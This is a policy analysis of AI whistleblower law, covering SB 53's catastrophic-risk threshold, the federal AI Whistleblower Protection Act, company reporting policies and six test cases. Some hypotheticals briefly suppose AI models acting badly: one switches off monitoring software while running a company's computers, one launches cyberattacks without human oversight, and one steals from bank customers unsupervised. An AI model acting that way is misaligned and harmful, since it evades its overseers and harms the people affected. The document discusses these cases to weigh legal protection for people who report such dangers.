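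AIWI has been less consistent about whether the law should protect people who go public. In their guide, Ganz and Koch advise against such protection because it would be unprecedented in the United States. In the amendments, they and their co-authors recommend it when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when there is imminent, serious danger. They again acknowledge that this would be unprecedented, but argue that a technology as risky as AI justifies it.

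In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues argued for a stronger federal bill by citing OpenAI's firing of a senior safety executive that January. OpenAI fired her within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that her departure was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The example does not establish that OpenAI retaliated, but because her concerns had nothing to do with mass casualties, it suggests that AIWI wants protection for people who raise concerns well below SB 53's threshold.

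### The Publish Your Policies campaign

AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies on July 30, 2025, at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill. AIWI's *AI Companies* lists more than 30 supporters, including the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and Psst.org, but not Whistleblower Aid. The campaign focuses on companies' internal policies because many whistleblowers go to their employer first. AIWI cites Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that three quarters of the people who received the commission's whistleblower awards had first raised their concerns internally.

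The campaign asks companies for two levels of transparency. At Level 1, which AIWI considers the minimum, a company should publish its full whistleblowing policy, including whom it protects, how the company investigates reports and which wrongdoing it covers. The company should also publish the most relevant related documents, such as its safety framework, so that outsiders can tell what would count as a breach. At Level 2, it should also publish evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and whistleblowers' satisfaction with the outcome.

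AIWI does not demand coverage of any particular kind of wrongdoing. A company could satisfy the campaign's demand to define the wrongdoing covered by publishing a policy that covers only crimes. AIWI warns that its ratings measure only transparency, not the quality of the policy. Groups that disagree about what should be covered can therefore all support the campaign, so their support does not show what they think a policy or a law should cover.

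The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supports the campaign, has separately judged the content of companies' policies. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 8 out of 10 for material scope, xAI 7 and Meta 5. The scores reflect clarity as well as breadth, which may explain xAI's fairly high score. In the institute's company survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI said that its policy explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that theirs also covered breaches of their safety frameworks and credible safety concerns that might not violate any policy.

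OpenAI was the only one of the six companies AIWI targeted that had published its policy when the campaign began. It did so in October 2024, after the controversy over its agreements with departing employees. Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025, which left Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral. Google told the Future of Life Institute that its code of conduct was public, but AIWI did not consider this enough. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company, which Koch declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. In January 2026 AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published, and it is unclear whether any of the remaining companies has published since.

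### What Anthropic and OpenAI let employees report

Anthropic's published policy is for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that it does not cover all violations of law or other kinds of misconduct. Anthropic said that other policies, which it had not yet published, dealt with those, so outsiders could not check most of what it had told the Future of Life Institute about what its policies covered.

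Anthropic's published policy resembles a violation-of-law standard, except that it covers breaches of the commitments in the company's own framework instead of breaches of the law. Employees can therefore report legal conduct, but an employee worried about a danger the framework does not address has to use another channel. Anthropic can also change what counts as a breach by revising the framework, which it updated in February 2026.

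State law may not protect every report covered by Anthropic's promise not to retaliate. Anthropic complies with California's SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. An employee in California who reports a breach of the framework can rely on the law, but one who reports a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy alone may have only Anthropic's promise, unless the breach also means the company has misled the public about catastrophic risk.

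By July 2026 Anthropic also described an emergency system for reporting harmful uses of its services and a forum for general safety concerns, but the only channel it described as anonymous was for potential breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. An employee who wanted to report some other danger anonymously would have a reason to present it as a breach. SB 53 requires large developers to offer covered employees an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic dangers, so Anthropic may have another channel it did not mention in this summary.

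OpenAI's policy is much broader. In the January 2026 version, OpenAI (2026) invites any good-faith concern that its technology "could pose a risk of harm to our customers, third parties or society". The policy sets no minimum number of victims, and its examples include biased outputs and features that could enable privacy violations. OpenAI assigns credible allegations of legal or policy violations to an investigation team, but it sends safety concerns to a review that checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

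AIWI had criticized OpenAI's previous policy for its "confusing material scope", because it was unclear what would trigger an independent investigation. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI said that the new category for safety concerns partly addressed this. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received the recommendations, so AIWI's influence is hard to judge.

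AIWI warns that even a broad internal policy does not create enforceable rights unless it says so explicitly, and that American tech companies typically reserve the right to dismiss employees at will. An OpenAI employee in California could follow the company's policy exactly when reporting a danger that broke no law and fell short of SB 53's threshold, and still have no claim under the state's whistleblower laws if the company retaliated. In October 2026, Koch argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that further dismissals at OpenAI had exposed the risks of relying on self-policing.

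## The arguments over a catastrophic-risk threshold, tested on cases

AIWI, LawAI and several independent lawyers and researchers have criticized SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Together, their arguments for a wider law rest on four claims:

1. Employees cannot reliably predict how many people a danger will hurt or how much damage it will do.
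2. A threshold will therefore silence some employees who have noticed a real catastrophe in the making.
3. Much of the harm that AI has already done is too small to reach the threshold.
4. Whistleblower laws in aviation, rail and finance set no minimum amount of harm.

The claims about prediction and silence should matter even to someone who cares only about catastrophes, but the claim about smaller harms will persuade only people who want AI whistleblower laws to cover those harms too.

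### Predicting the size of a disaster

LawAI calls catastrophic risk a "high and difficult-to-calculate bar" and expects it to discourage reports, because AI risks are new and nobody can say exactly what harm they will cause. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, adds that companies facing retaliation claims argue for narrow readings of qualifying phrases like SB 53's. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a grassroots transparency group, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" and would have to prove how much damage was coming.

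Rosenberg overstates the difficulty. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe there is a material risk of harm on that scale, and for some dangers this is easy to show. Anyone who reasonably believes that a model could help someone release a contagious virus also has reason to believe that more than 50 people could fall seriously ill. LawAI's example of a danger that might kill 49 people is also less troubling than it sounds, because the threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, and an accident that killed 49 people would usually injure others.

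The reasonable-cause test helps much less when the size of a danger is unknown, because it protects an employee whose estimate turns out to be wrong but not one who has no estimate. Suppose an engineer finds that a model left to run a company's computers sometimes switches off the monitoring software. One customer might lose an afternoon's work, or the damage might reach a billion dollars. The engineer has good evidence of a danger but almost none of its size. Under the substantial and specific danger standard, she would still have to show that the danger was serious, but not put a number on it.

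It is harder to show that the threshold has kept anyone quiet. AIWI worries about "false negatives", meaning people who fail to report a potential catastrophe, but neither AIWI nor the other critics identify an AI employee who stayed silent for this reason. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Attorney General must publish an anonymized summary of covered employees' reports every year from 2027, but these summaries will not show how many people decided not to report. It is still reasonable to predict that the threshold will keep some employees quiet, because they have to decide before any court has ruled on their case and may lose their jobs if they guess wrong.

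### Smaller harms and existing law

Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, lawyers at a firm that represents whistleblowers, argue in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that SB 53 does not cover many of the risks whistleblowers have raised. They mention biased hiring algorithms, damage to children's mental health and the energy costs of data centers.

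Defenders of the threshold can reply that SB 53 was never meant for these problems. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk followed advice from the governor's expert working group to concentrate on dangers that earlier technologies did not pose, according to a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, went further and argued that California did not need a special AI whistleblower law, because section 1102.5 already protected reports of illegal conduct and drew a clear line that everyone understood.

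They are right about harms that the law plainly forbids, such as fraud and discrimination, but much less convincing about new technology, where it can take years to find out what is illegal. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. Services using slightly different technology soon replaced it, and lower courts found them lawful. The Supreme Court did not reverse those decisions until 2005.

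Bullock and Arnold also imagine a company whose tests show that a model can plan cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage once a user gets around its safeguards. The company adds weak protections, publicly misrepresents the results and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether this would be illegal. SB 53 has since banned false statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban may not cover this case because the damage is far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The threshold therefore limits what counts as a violation of SB 53 as well as which dangers employees can report.

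The business groups also claimed that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people who report substantial dangers to public health or safety. Ronickher and Rothberg describe the act as covering fraud against investors and violations of securities rules. California employees may have another option, since courts there allow claims for dismissals that violate public policy. Luskin thinks this gives AI workers significant rights. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labor law blog OnLabor, agrees that such a claim might succeed but thinks people will speak up only if the law assures them beforehand that they won't be fired.

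### Laws in other industries

The comparison with other industries is sound on the main point. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (Bullock and Arnold, April 2025) quotes the Illinois law, the law for federal employees, and the law for railroad workers, which protects good-faith reports of "a hazardous safety or security condition". None of the three requires a minimum amount of harm. LawAI calls SB 53's casualty threshold unprecedented and notes that New York's law covers significant harm to a single person.

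Finance is a weaker comparison because the Dodd-Frank Act deals with violations of securities law. Luskin points out that the Act sets no monetary threshold for protection from retaliation. That makes it a precedent for having no minimum threshold, but not for protecting warnings about dangers that break no law.

The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads and found it weaker on every measure. The newspaper misread the law on one of these measures, whether employees could report a danger before it caused harm. It treated the list of "critical safety incidents", most of which involve harm that has already happened, as a list of what employees may report, and Luskin seems to do the same. The list actually determines which employees the law covers. The criticism of the threshold does not depend on this mistake.

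New York and Illinois already apply the substantial and specific danger standard to every industry, including AI. One could object that the standard suits railroads better than AI, because railroads are well understood and AI researchers often disagree about what is dangerous. The business groups made a similar argument and complained that even SB 53's wording was too subjective, but they cite no problems in either state in the parts of their letter that the committee quotes.

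### Unfair claims, trade secrets and busy agencies

Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group, co-sponsored SB 53 and defended its limits. Its vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people had access to the protections, many more might use them unfairly against companies. He said Encode also took seriously companies' wish to protect trade secrets.

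Gandhi was mainly defending limits on who can report. A threshold would also reduce the number of claims, but it would do little to protect trade secrets. An employee who warns that a model could help make a weapon may have to reveal far more sensitive information than one who reports a biased chatbot.

A better way to protect secrets is to limit who can receive a report. Both SB 53 and the federal bill protect only disclosures made to the government or within the company, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees take secrets to competitors, but they think limiting the recipients prevents this. In their comments to the working group, they also recommended a secure government hotline or office for AI reports. Limiting the recipients mostly resolves the concern about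 secrets, as long as agencies can keep the information safe.

It does not answer the worry about unfair claims. An employee about to lose her job for poor work could report a minor safety problem and then accuse the company of retaliation. The reasonable-belief test would defeat an invented concern, and under SB 53 an employer wins if it proves that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. But the employer must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, and has to pay for its defense. Gandhi's objection has some force, though nobody in the debate has estimated how common such claims would be.

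Agencies might also receive more reports than they can handle. AIWI answers that only "hundreds or low thousands" of people are in a position to report the risks SB 53 was meant to cover. This is a good answer for a law limited to frontier developers, even one with no threshold, but not for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which applies to employers throughout the economy. Ronickher and Rothberg write that 78% of organizations have adopted AI tools, so there could be millions of potential whistleblowers. Under the federal bill, reports about lawful dangers would have to be filtered mostly by the words "substantial and specific."

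Agencies may lack expertise and legal power no matter how many reports they receive. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behavior. A threshold would not solve either problem. AIWI's suggestions would help more. It asked California to provide technical expertise to the office that receives reports, and to set up a service that helps employees judge the scale of a risk before they report it.

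### How SB 53 became narrower

SB 53 already had a threshold in April 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis that month, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). But at that point the bill protected every employee of the developers it covered. By July it also protected outside companies that assessed catastrophic risks, and their staff, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

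A comparison of the July version with the text of September 5 shows that the legislature lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50 but narrowed the bill in other ways:

- It limited the new protections to employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, and removed outside contractors.
- It required the harm to come from a "single incident", where the July version had also allowed a "scheme, or course of conduct".
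- It stopped counting cyberattacks in which a model merely assists a human attacker.
- It excluded lawful federal activity and information that is publicly available elsewhere.
- It required a danger to "public health or safety" resulting from the catastrophic risk, where the July version had required only the risk.

Luskin criticizes the federal exclusion by pointing to the nuclear tests in Nevada, which were lawful but killed people and damaged the health of others.

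Two early supporters of the bill expressed regret to the San Francisco Public Press. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, called it "concerning" that the bill now covered fewer people. Rosenberg objected to the narrower coverage and also to the bill's restriction to catastrophic threats, although Oakland Privacy had supported the April version, which had a higher casualty threshold.

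It is still unclear who asked for which change. The Assembly committee's September analysis says only that the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Adam Billen of Encode testified that the final amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Senator Wiener's staff told the San Francisco Public Press that he had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". This does not show that either asked for weaker whistleblower protections. Wiener said he could not recall the details, his office declined to name those involved, and the Senate Rules Committee withheld any direct communications with him.

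Supporters of a threshold often assume that a narrow bill is easier to pass. SB 53 became law, while the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which has no threshold, had not left committee more than a year after its introduction. But broad personal scope does not seem to have been a serious obstacle for SB 53 at first. The April version covered all employees, yet the Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition to it, and the Senate approved the bill 37 to 0 before the Assembly took it up. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the final version passed the Senate 29 to 8. By then the bill also placed transparency duties on companies, which probably explains much of the opposition. The Senate never voted on a version without a threshold, so the votes cannot show how one would have done.

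### Six cases

The table below shows how each law's wording applies to a California employee who reports to an appropriate government agency. The SB 53 column covers only the catastrophic-risk clause, as it applies to an employee who works for a frontier developer and has the safety responsibilities the law requires.

| Case | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
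| Chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm | Uncertain; the employee must identify a broken law | Almost certainly not | Probably |
| Biased hiring tool | Yes, if the employee reasonably believes it breaks discrimination law | No | Probably, as a violation of federal law |
| Copyrighted training data | Probably, but depends on reasonable belief | No | Probably, but depends on reasonable belief |
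| Risk estimated at $500 million | Only if it involves a violation | Probably not | Uncertain if the loss is purely financial |
| Power-grid failure costing over $1 billion | Only if it involves a violation | Probably not | Probably |
| Model that might help make a biological weapon | Only if it involves a violation | Probably, if the help is "expert-level" | Probably, if the company has failed to respond |

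Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. A family can win a lawsuit about a dangerous product without showing that the company broke a statute or regulation, so a win for his parents would not necessarily mean section 1102.5 protects an employee who reported the danger. The employee would need to point to a law, such as a ban on deceiving consumers about safety.

When an Assembly member asked Wiener about worst-case scenarios, he said that chatbots pushing children toward suicide "may or may not" fit SB 53's definitions. Under the bill's text, they very likely don't. One death is too few, and even 51 deaths following separate conversations would probably not count as a single incident. The July wording about a "course of conduct" would have made it easier to add the deaths together, although the model would still have needed one of the listed dangerous capabilities.

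Gantt considers a similar case, in which an employee reveals that a model causes emotional dependence and contributes to psychosis. He thinks this would "certainly" count as a substantial and specific danger to public health under the federal bill. That seems likely, but the employee would also need to reasonably believe that the company had failed to respond appropriately.

A violation-of-law standard works well for the biased hiring tool, because discrimination in hiring is already illegal. The federal bill may cover the tool less clearly than it seems to, because one of its definitions excludes everyday commercial software that merely has AI built in, such as word processors. An employer might argue that ordinary recruitment software belongs in this category, though the bill's broader definition of AI includes machine learning techniques and may defeat that argument.

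Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee, spoke out in 2024 about the company's use of copyrighted material to build ChatGPT. Copyright infringement violates federal law, but AI companies argue that training on such material is lawful. A whistleblower's protection depends on whether it was reasonable at the time to believe the training was unlawful, so an employee could keep protection even if the company later won in court. SB 53's clause does not apply, because the copying is part of building a model and threatens nobody's health or safety.

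A warning about a $500 million risk, AIWI's example, could meet the catastrophic-risk threshold and still go unprotected. Suppose a tester expects a model, acting without supervision, to steal about that much from bank customers. If she also sees a real chance of losses over $1 billion, she could argue that this is a "foreseeable and material risk" of a catastrophe. But she would still have to show a danger to public health or safety, and stolen money may not be one. The same problem could arise under the federal bill, whose danger clause covers only public safety, public health and national security. Removing the threshold would therefore not automatically protect warnings about purely financial losses.

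Whether SB 53 covers a power grid failure depends on how the failure happens. Mismanagement under an operator's control probably falls outside all three of the law's routes to catastrophe, but a cyberattack that the model launches without meaningful human oversight falls within one. If a person directs the same attack, LawAI reads the law as excluding it, even though one of Wiener's stated worries was models that make it easier to shut down the grid. The federal bill makes no such distinctions, and a major blackout would clearly endanger public safety.

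SB 53 handles the biological weapon case best, but "might help" leaves room for argument. The law requires "expert-level assistance" and excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The Assembly committee's September analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and obtained detailed protocols for making them. A company could say all of this came from published research. The employee could answer that the model had assembled it into instructions a novice could follow. The analysis supports the employee's argument, because it contrasts a search engine that finds information about pathogens with a model that combines the information and guides the user through making a pathogen.
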